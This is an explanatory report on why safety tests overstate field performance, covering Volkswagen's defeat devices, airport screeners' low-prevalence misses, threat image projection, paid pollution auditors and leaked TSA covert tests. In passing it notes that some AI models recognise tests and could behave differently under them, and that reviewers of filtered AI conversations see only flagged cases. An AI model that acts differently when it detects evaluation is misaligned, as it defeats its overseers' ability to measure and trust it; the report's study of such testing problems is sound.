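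In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act, putting NOx emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the defeat device code in *How They Did It*. They blame the official tests for being standardised and for measuring only tailpipe emissions, without examining the software. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, one of the team, told UC San Diego.

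### Road tests and independent checks

EPA kept the laboratory test, but it responded within days by telling carmakers that it would add evaluations designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

European regulators were already working on a road test when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) had combined the West Virginia results with European data, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Nearly all the European data came from members of the working group drafting the new rules. In 2016 the European Commission made a road test with portable instruments a mandatory part of approving new cars. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so the software has no fixed speed profile to recognise, and the car is tested in conditions that the laboratory rollers don't reproduce.

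A road test at approval is still limited because the manufacturer knows it is happening and the car is new. European rules now also provide for emissions tests of cars in service, which can reveal wear and poor durability. In market surveillance, authorities also test cars independently of the manufacturer after the model has gone on sale, so the manufacturer can't rely on a carefully prepared car to represent the rest.

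Testers can also use repeated tests of this kind to look for cheating directly. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German and colleagues, 2019) describes how systematic vehicle tests can reveal suspicious emissions control strategies. For example, a tester can change one condition that should barely matter, such as the order of the phases in a driving cycle, and see whether emissions jump.

### Three sources of a gap

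The airport machines, the body scanners and the Volkswagens all performed differently in the field from what their certificates implied, but for different reasons.

| Source of the gap | Clearest case | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product degrades | Trace detectors and liquid scanners | A unit from the field fails the original laboratory test | Maintenance, and regular laboratory retests of units from the field |
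| The test conditions are unrepresentative | Body scanners tested without officers; vehicle C in the hills | Performance changes when the laboratory adds realistic conditions | A wider range of test conditions, and trials in normal use with the usual staff |
| The product behaves differently when tested | Volkswagen's diesels | Performance changes when a tester alters only the signs of a test | Varied, independent tests that resemble normal use, and inspection of the software |

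A tester who finds a gap can check these possibilities in order, first by retesting a unit from the field in the laboratory. Vehicles A and B passed this retest, which made wear an unlikely cause. The tester can then add field conditions to the laboratory test one at a time. If adding hills or real officers produces the poor result, the original test was too narrow. If the gap remains, the tester can keep the task almost the same and change only the clues that might reveal it is a test. For example, if a car's emissions on the rollers multiply when someone turns the steering wheel, the car is very probably detecting the test.

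Comparing laboratory and field results can't by itself separate the causes of a gap, because road driving changes both the driving conditions and the clues that a test is under way. The West Virginia team therefore measured an enormous gap in 2014 but couldn't say what caused it. Large amounts of field data have the same limitation. ICCT (2020) listed tampering, unreported defects, undiscovered defeat devices and the effects of speed and weather among the things more data from real driving could reveal. Any of these could cause a high reading from a passing car, so someone would still have to examine the car.

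The wrong remedy can also be falsely reassuring. If EPA had retested Volkswagen's cars on the standard cycle every year, they would probably have passed every year. A more realistic cycle would have helped only until engineers programmed the software to recognise it. Some AI models can also recognise tests, though nobody programmed them to. Surprise tests of the worn trace detectors, however, would have revealed nothing more than announced ones, because a machine that cannot detect a test performs just as badly when the test is announced.

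Software updates complicate the first row of the table because they can change a product that hasn't worn out. TSA added a detection upgrade to its new CT scanners before DHS had assessed it, according to HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*. Even if an upgrade improves detection, the old laboratory result no longer describes the machine in use. Products should therefore be retested after every significant update as well as on a fixed schedule.

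Field test results vary more than laboratory results. Vehicle A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one highway run and 0.81 on another, when it was in rush-hour traffic and its soot filter was cleaning itself. A single road trip is enough to identify a car that emits 20 times the limit, but it can't reliably distinguish a car that emits 20% too much from one that meets the limit. To do that, a regulator needs many trips or a controlled laboratory test.

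## Experiments on people who search for rare threats

Even a scanner that still performs as certified depends on people to inspect its images and respond to its alarms. Operator drift happens when these people gradually stray from the procedure or level of alertness that the certifiers assumed. Psychologists have studied two likely causes, long periods of watching and the rarity of real threats. Rarity seems to matter more for people who inspect X-ray images.

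### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people watched a clock hand and reported occasional irregularities in its movement. They detected fewer of them as time went on. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* recounts that the sessions lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people found it hard to keep up their attention.

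People searching for rare threats often perform worse within 15 to 20 minutes. They find fewer targets, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly. Researchers still disagree about why, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field's first 75 years. Some think that monotony lets attention wander, and others think that the effort uses up limited mental resources.

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, probably because of this research. But an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision, so a screener whose attention lapses briefly won't necessarily miss a threat. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) had 71 professional screeners inspect baggage images in a laboratory for an hour. After half an hour or more, they could still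 tell threats from harmless items as well as at the start, with or without breaks, although those without breaks reported more distress.

Buser then ran a four-month study at a European airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. Their detection of test images fell during a session only when they inspected many images per minute. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar pattern, in which detection fell by two percentage points over half an hour at busy times. Buser's screeners could stop when they felt tired, and on average did so after 35 minutes, so these results don't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

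### Misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search artificial baggage images and varied the prevalence, which is the share of images that contain a target. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, these volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked.

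Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many such misses were slips. Someone who has pressed the "no target" key dozens of times in a row may press it again before registering what is on the screen. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the misses largely disappeared. Slips explain some laboratory results, but other researchers have found the effect in tasks where hasty key presses are less likely to explain it, including searches for road hazards and skin lesions.

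The effect also seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. Players of the mobile game *Airport Scanner* looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When one of these 30 was present, players found it only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

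People look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. CREST's *Detecting rare targets* adds that people often look straight at a rare target and fail to identify it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public searching for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If this also holds for professionals, rarity and lapses of attention are more closely linked than older research assumed.

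### Trained screeners and radiologists

Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained TSA officers, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat and the officers received feedback on their answers. In the other blocks, at most 5% of bags did and there was no feedback. The officers found a larger share of the threats in the fourth block than in the first three, and they still did better in the fifth than in the first three, so the benefit lasted at least briefly. The design can't fully separate the effect of more threats from that of feedback.

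Buser's laboratory study also varied how common threats were. When one image in eight contained a threat, the screeners found a smaller share of the threats and raised fewer false alarms than when half the images did. Buser had told them the prevalence in advance, but their false alarm rates took about 20 minutes to adjust. Screeners apparently learn how common threats are from the work, so telling them to expect an attack may have little effect on how they search.

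The best evidence from a real workplace comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a hospital study that slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty showed confirmed cancers and fifty came from healthy women. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

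| | Normal clinical work | Laboratory session |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were clearly visible to an expert who was expecting cancers. Each of the other eight was found by at least one of the six. That is weaker evidence that they were visible, because six readers have six chances to find a cancer.

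The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no patients to care for. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, but the laboratory may also have had fewer interruptions and less time pressure. Wolfe cautioned in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the team chose the cases for the experiment, so the 30% does not measure how many cancers the hospital misses overall.

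### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

In signal detection theory, a searcher may miss a target because their sensitivity is low or their decision threshold is high. Sensitivity is how well the searcher can tell threats from harmless items. The decision threshold is how much evidence the searcher needs before raising an alarm, and it works like a machine's alarm threshold.

Suppose every bag gives a screener some level of suspicion, which we can put on a numerical scale. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a threat average 2. Both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, so here it is 2. The screener stops every bag whose suspicion exceeds a threshold *t*. Then:

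Miss rate = Φ(*t* − 2)

False alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The neutral threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. The table shows what happens when the screener raises the threshold by one unit and checks 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain a threat.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Threats missed | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
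| 1 (neutral) | 16% | 16% | About 2 | 157 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 | 23 |

The screener's ability is the same in both rows. The higher threshold triples the misses but cuts the total number of mistakes from about 159 to 28. A screener who simply tries to be right as often as possible will therefore drift towards it when threats are rare. With a sensitivity of 2 and a prevalence *p*, the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes is

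*t* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

The formula gives the neutral threshold when half the bags contain a threat, a threshold of 2 when about 12% do, and 3.3 when 1% do. At 3.3, the screener would miss 90% of threats. The formula weights misses and false alarms equally. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence is the neutral one again. Airport security presumably wants a low threshold because misses are so much worse, but screeners see almost only harmless bags, which pushes their threshold up.

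The volunteers in the 2005 study shifted their decision threshold by less than the optimal amount given by the formula. If their sensitivity stayed the same, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of just under one standard deviation.

It is harder to show that sensitivity stays the same. Buser found that the simple model made screeners look more sensitive when threats were rare, which is implausible. Suspicion probably varies more among bags with threats than among harmless ones, because some weapons are obvious and others barely visible. Buser estimated that the spread was about one and a half times as wide for bags with threats, and correcting for this removed the difference in sensitivity. But Buser estimated the spread by comparing the two levels of prevalence, which largely assumes that prevalence changes only the threshold.

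The mammogram results don't fit a pure shift very well either. In the simple model, a shift that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. Part of the difference may be chance, since there were 50 healthy cases. The radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue during a normal working day. If so, rarity does not explain all the extra misses.

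### Fatigue, skipped steps and shortcuts

Fatigue can lower sensitivity itself. If it cut the screener's sensitivity from 2 to 1 and the threshold stayed neutral, misses and false alarms would both rise from 16% to 31%. A raised threshold increases misses but reduces false alarms, so a manager needs both rates to tell the two problems apart. *Beyond detection rate* criticises vigilance research for relying on the detection rate alone, which hides this distinction. Rest may help a tired screener, but it doesn't make bombs more common, so it may not correct a threshold that rose because bombs are rare.

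Over a session, airport screeners seem to change how readily they flag a bag more than they tire. In a four-hour laboratory study that Buser describes, screeners found fewer threats in the last hour than in the first, but they also raised fewer false alarms and worked faster, and their measured ability to tell threats from harmless items did not fall. In Buser's field study, busy screeners made faster decisions and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser interprets this as a way of saving effort.

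Guards can also fail by skipping a step. A guard who omits the second search after an alarm may have judged the first image correctly, and changing the threshold for that judgement would not help. A supervisor can find skipped steps by watching the work or checking records.

Over months or years, a whole team may come to accept a shortcut because nothing bad has happened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. An hour-long laboratory experiment can't reproduce it. Buser's four-month study found the opposite trend, with screeners gradually taking longer over each image, sending more bags for a hand search and finding more of the test images. But the screeners knew they were in a study, and the contents of passengers' bags change with the seasons.

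### Threat image projection

Many airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect with threat image projection (TIP). The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. Each inserted threat is a seeded test, a harmless case slipped into the normal workload to see whether someone catches it. Screeners know that the system is running but not which bags it will use.

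TIP is meant to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback, which they otherwise hardly ever get. It also measures their performance. In the European Union, a screener who finds too few of the fictional threats has to retrain.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic, either because the software had placed the item badly or because no attacker would hide it there, as with a gun on top of a small purse. They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it put the threat in a bag. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so TIP scores are likely to overstate how well screeners would find real threats.

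*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared screeners' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at one European airport, in which screeners found 79% of the prohibited items hidden in baggage. A TIP score one standard deviation above average was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

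The difficulty of the covert test affected detection far more than the screener's TIP score did. Buser and colleagues' fitted model implies that, at one of the airport's checkpoints, a screener with an average score would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. The true difference may be smaller, because the airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after learning the result and may have rated missed items as harder.

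Measuring a single screener's performance also takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 TIP images gave a rough indication of performance if the images were hard enough, but a decision about retraining would need about 200 or more. The average score at the airport rose over four years, and the team couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

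These studies show that TIP measures something useful, but not how much it raises detection, because none compared similar checkpoints with and without it. Laboratory evidence on related methods is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. In a breast-screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image. Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), higher rewards for rare targets improved detection, but prevalence still had the stronger effect.

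Even with TIP, prevalence is only a few per cent, which is low by the standards of these experiments. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat. TIP also tests only the reading of X-ray images, so it can't replace covert tests, which also cover hand searches and pat-downs.

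### Searchers with automated help

Software now marks suspicious areas for many searchers, including radiologists and the officers who operate body scanners. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) studied people who searched mammograms with the help of such markings. When a cancer lay outside the marked area, people were more likely to misidentify it. But when people used the software to look for several kinds of target, the low-prevalence effect did not appear. Automated help may therefore protect against the low-prevalence effect while making people less careful about whatever the software misses. Testing the software and the searcher separately would not reveal this interaction. The problem is worse for human reviewers of flagged AI conversations if they never see the unflagged ones, because they then have no chance to catch what the filter misses.

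Even with automation, real threats remain rare for the people who check the alarms. In the invented checkpoint described earlier, only about 0.4% of alarms at the low threshold were real, close to the prevalence of cancer in breast screening. The low-prevalence effect may therefore apply to people who check alarms too, although the image experiments did not test pat-downs or hand searches.

### From the experiments to real checkpoints

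The experiments make it very plausible that rarity increases misses at airports, but they don't measure how large the increase is there. A laboratory volunteer usually looks for one set of targets at a fixed prevalence, whereas an airport screener may never see a real bomb but stops bags for forbidden liquids all day. Those frequent finds might keep the screener's threshold for stopping a bag low, or they might train the screener to look for bottles and overlook everything else. The results from *Airport Scanner* suggest that the second possibility deserves attention.

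Rarity alone can't explain why some checkpoints do much better than others. In the 1998 joint test, foreign screeners found more than twice as many test objects as American screeners, although real weapons were presumably rare in both countries. Differences in training, staff turnover or working methods must have mattered too.

The experiments also do little to explain the leaked airport result of 2015. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites it as an example of the high miss rates that baggage screeners face, but the auditors probably hid many of the items on their bodies, where officers would have to find them by pat-down rather than on an X-ray image. The airport miss rate of 96% is also far above the roughly 30% in the experiments of 2005 and 2013.

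To find out how much of the problem comes from a raised threshold, an airport would have to record its screeners' false alarms as well as their misses. Buser and colleagues could not count false alarms, because the TIP system recorded only how many ordinary bags the screeners rejected. Many of those rejections were correct because the bags broke the rules, for instance by containing too much liquid.

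## Evidence on incentives: who pays the tester and who acts on the result

Rare threats and tired screeners can explain missed weapons, but not why an organisation would rely on weak tests or leave a known problem unfixed for years. Organisations often choose who tests their safeguards and usually decide what to do about the results. The best evidence that this matters comes from a trial with Indian factories.

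### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm, which sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. A firm that reports high readings may lose the customer. The rules include some protection against this pressure. For example, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports.

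Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial. It covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the trial made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
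- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and always unannounced. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the back-checks earned more.

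Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants that still hired their own auditors, without telling those auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The percentages below are approximate.

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
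| Plants in the new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, many of the false readings were just inside the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-checks fell in that range. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000.

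Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence on false reports is therefore stronger than the evidence on pollution.

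The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also concerned auditors who misreported measurements, whereas Volkswagen made the measurement itself misleading. An AI developer that chose and paid the outside testers of its filter would give them the same conflict of interest as the auditors, though the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### Airport staff who test their colleagues

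Local TSA staff ran most of the agency's covert tests of screeners, working under the airport director responsible for those screeners. In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. GAO reported in September 2016 that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones. The scores are classified, so the size of the difference is not public.

TSA officials suspected that screeners had recognised the local testers. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find anonymous people to play passengers. One small airport tended to use new recruits or staff from other agencies, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

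TSA later set up a headquarters team to run the same test scenarios as the local teams. In its April 2019 report, GAO compared the headquarters and local results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, the headquarters team recorded lower checkpoint detection rates than the local teams, and the difference was larger than TSA considered acceptable. GAO staff also watched 22 local and headquarters tests. Screeners passed all the local tests GAO watched and failed many of the headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that officers often knew about a test because the local team always used the same bag.

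But the two teams' results for checked baggage agreed closely enough to meet TSA's standard. If local teams had made their tests easier or marked them generously, their checked baggage scores should have been too high as well. Officers who screen checked bags usually don't see the passenger, so they have fewer chances to recognise a tester. Recognition at the checkpoint therefore seems a more likely cause of the difference than deliberate leniency.

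Incentives may still have allowed the problem to last, because a local director had little reason to correct a mistake that raised the airport's score. TSA also gave the local teams' detection rates to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' spending and performance. From fiscal year 2018, TSA included the difference between the two teams' results in its performance reviews of local directors, so that an inflated score could count against them. The difference had generally narrowed by the first half of that year, but at checkpoints it was still too large. TSA was also trying to improve the tests in other ways, so the new reviews may not have caused the change.

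### How testers lose their cover

In August 2003, control room staff at San Francisco airport began warning screeners about covert tests. They followed testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, then told screeners when one was coming. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that local managers from both TSA and its screening contractor had directed this. The contractor was taking part in a pilot programme for private screening, so bad results could have lost it business, although the inspector general did not establish a motive. Managers ordered an end to the warnings in May 2004. The inspector general investigated only after a screener complained in writing that November.

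Another warning reached TSA staff across the country. In April 2006, the inspector general's auditors began covert tests at 14 airports, mainly of access controls run by airlines and airport authorities. On 28 April, when they were at the third airport, a TSA communications office sent a message headed "Notice of possible security test" to about 388 staff. It described the auditors' methods and one tester's appearance. A senior official who had not approved the message recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). At least four recipients worked at airports the auditors had yet to visit. Nobody told the inspector general, so the auditors had no chance to change their methods or replace the testers at the remaining 11 airports.

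TSA replied that airport police had already spread the warning, that the duty officer thought the testers might be impostors, and that nobody had meant to tip anyone off. The inspector general agreed that the warning began outside TSA but did not believe the explanation about impostors. The message referred to tests by federal agencies, and TSA had not reported any suspected impostors to the police or to its own intelligence staff. The duty officer may have been confused, but the senior official who recalled the message already knew about the tests and could have told the inspector general about the leak.

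The incident is good evidence that covert tests easily lose their secrecy. It is weaker evidence that TSA meant to cheat, because the inspector general did not show that anyone at the remaining airports acted on the warning.

News of a test can also spread between neighbouring airports. After the inspector general criticised tests in Jackson, Mississippi, TSA promised to stop testing several nearby airports around the same time, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing*. By 2019 TSA's inspection office was testing several checkpoints at an airport at once and leaving after the first round. Its managers told GAO that they couldn't reliably stop news of a test from reaching other checkpoints once officers at one checkpoint knew about it.

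### Findings that stayed open

A covert test that stays secret improves security only if someone acts on the result. Between March 2003 and June 2007, TSA's inspection office made 43 recommendations based on its covert tests, and by 2008 TSA had carried out 25 of them, according to Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008). The recommendations included extra training and clearer screening procedures.

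TSA headquarters sent airports a report every six months with recommendations and the national results of the screener tests. GAO found in 2016 that local directors did not have to follow the recommendations and that headquarters did not record whether they had. TSA then began to require written plans for correcting the problems and to follow up on them.

In 2015, TSA set up an agency-wide process for weaknesses that no single office could fix. A committee assigns each weakness to an office, which must develop a remedy. TSA's inspection office submitted nine weaknesses it had found in covert tests. GAO reported that the process had not resolved any of them by September 2018. TSA had closed one after two years, but only because the responsible office had separately changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. Three of those had waited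 four, five and seven months to be assigned to an office.

Only three of the nine weaknesses directly concerned the screening of passengers and baggage. TSA had also introduced temporary measures for some of the weaknesses whose cases were still open. But the process had no deadlines for individual steps, so a case could stay open for years without anyone missing a deadline.

### The shoe-screening report

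More recently, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, found through covert tests that TSA's scanners might not have been adequate for this policy. Much of the chronology comes from Cuffari's letters, which CBS News quoted in March 2026. The first two dates come from a letter by Senator Tammy Duckworth, published by Capitol Releases.

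| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Noem introduces the policy |
| 26 August 2025 | Cuffari sends Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rarely used notice of an urgent problem |
| 18 September 2025 | The department limits access to a key finding to 13 people |
| 1 November 2025 | Cuffari issues the final report |
| 30 January 2026 | The deadline for the department's response passes |
| 4 March 2026 | Cuffari tells TSA that he has received no evidence of any corrective action |

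The 13 people included seven department employees but none of TSA's leaders. Sharing the finding more widely required Noem's written permission. Cuffari wrote in February that his office had been unable to discuss the project properly with TSA since the September restriction. He had unsuccessfully asked the department to lift the restriction.

Such a finding could help an attacker, and the results of the 2015 tests had leaked, so there are good reasons to keep it secret. But that doesn't explain why the department would withhold it from the leaders of the agency that had to fix the problem. The letters don't rule out that TSA's leaders learned of it in some other way.

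The department disputes Cuffari's account. Noem told lawmakers under oath that all the report's recommendations had been implemented. She and the department also denied suppressing the report and said they had dealt with the weaknesses, according to Particle.news' *DHS Watchdog Flags Security Gap After Noem Ended TSA Shoes-Off Rule*. Both accounts could be partly true, because the department could have acted without sending Cuffari the evidence. However, its formal response was due within 90 days, and it had not sent one by early March.

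In April, Duckworth became the first lawmaker to call directly for an end to the shoes-on policy, according to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes on policy* (2026). Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, defended the policy at a House hearing in November and said it had never put travellers at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*). The public can't check his claim because the report is classified.

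Cuffari was also in a wider dispute with the department. On 2 March he told Congress in a letter that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. The letter, which Peters (2026) attached to one of his own, listed 11 cases in which the department had refused access to records or information, but did not mention the shoe-screening report. In reply to an earlier complaint, the department's chief lawyer had said that Cuffari's office must justify its requests more fully, and had suggested that it might go on "fishing expeditions".

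An inspector general is more independent than an airport's own testers, but still works inside the department. By law, the Secretary can stop some of the office's projects on national security grounds, after giving written reasons. Cuffari wrote that no Secretary had ever formally used this power against his office, but that Noem had recently asked for a list of all his open cases to consider using it.

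### Why the pressure runs towards leniency

When a screener misses a weapon, usually nobody finds out, because the passenger boards the plane and in most cases nothing happens. A false alarm delays a passenger, who may complain, and many false alarms create a visible queue. Managers therefore hear far more about the problems caused by strict screening than about those caused by lenient screening. Queues also influence policy. When TSA introduced faster screening for selected passengers in 2011, one of its aims was to shorten lines and waiting times, according to GAO (2016).

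The signal detection model described earlier gives an idea of how strong this pressure could be. Suppose again that 1% of bags contain a threat and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the neutral threshold of 1 is best for the public. The manager hears about every false alarm but only a share *v* of the misses. The threshold that minimises the harm the manager hears about is then

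*t* = 1 + ½ ln(1 / *v*)

| Share of misses the manager hears about | Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The manager in this model is honest and simply responds to the available information. The model exaggerates, since real managers know that they don't hear about most misses and many care about security, but it shows why good intentions may not be enough.

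Covert tests reveal a larger share of misses, but a high miss rate reflects badly on managers. A manager may therefore prefer local testers to outsiders, or be slow to investigate why the scores look so good. The official who receives a bad result may also have approved the policy that caused it, as Noem had with the shoe policy, so acting on the result would mean admitting a mistake.

### Money and difficulty as rival explanations

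A lack of money or technical solutions could also explain weak tests and slow responses. TSA told GAO that some remedies needed new technology and cooperation between several offices, and that changes of leadership and staff had delayed others. The manager of the airport testing programme blamed limited resources for the failure to improve the local tests. These explanations are believable. Changing incentives won't make a scanner detect something it physically can't, and inspectors attributed the 2015 failures partly to technology.

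But some of the missing steps needed little time or money. TSA could have named an owner for each weakness within days and bought different bags for the local testers. In 2006, its officials could have told the inspector general about the leaked message in one phone call. Lifting the restriction on the shoe-screening finding would have taken almost no effort. A lapse in the department's funding was straining TSA by March 2026, but it began after the January deadline.

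Easy steps can also go undone because an organisation is badly run. With no deadlines and frequent staff changes, a case can stay open even if everyone wants it closed. Bad management could explain the eight weaknesses still open in 2018 about as well as incentives could. It explains the shoe-screening case less well, since the department deliberately restricted the finding and did not reverse that decision when Cuffari asked.

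The Gujarat trial separates the effect of higher pay from the effect of other incentives better than the airport cases do. The new fee was nearly double the old average, which made the measurements easier to afford, but the extra money alone probably doesn't explain why auditors became more honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would typically have done better by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings, but the prospect of back-checks gave auditors a reason to take real ones.

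In the second year, the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, but the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Reported pollution at plants in the new system immediately rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the other plants. The researchers did not randomise the timing of the pay change, so something else that changed at the same moment might explain the rise. Higher pay overall can't explain it, because the average fee was the same.

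A fee that covered the cost of an audit was probably still necessary. Duflo and colleagues argue that assigning auditors at random would not be enough without one. They also expect that a higher fee without back-checks would have achieved little, because plants could have paid the auditors on the side.

### When covert tests brought change

Agencies sometimes act quickly on a bad result. In 2015 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, summoned TSA's leaders within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary test results and ordered an immediate plan to correct the problems. According to GAO, he also told TSA in June to revise its screening procedures and retrain every screener and supervisor. In November the DHS Office of Inspector General told Congress that the response had been "swift and definite", with significant changes to TSA's leadership, training and policy. The inspector general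 had less reason than the department to praise the response, so this testimony is fairly strong evidence that the tests led to action.

TSA had carried out 25 recommendations by 2008, and successful intrusions into secure airport areas fell after inspectors published their results in 1999. Both are further evidence that agencies sometimes act on test results. Agencies can evidently overcome pressure towards leniency when a senior official wants a problem fixed or the public knows about it.

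Publicity may have helped in 2015, when the results leaked on 1 June, but Johnson's first response came after the preliminary results and may not have been prompted by the leak. We can't tell from the known cases how much publicity matters in general. Outsiders rarely hear about it when an agency quietly fixes a weakness it found in a secret test, so the public record probably undercounts these successes.

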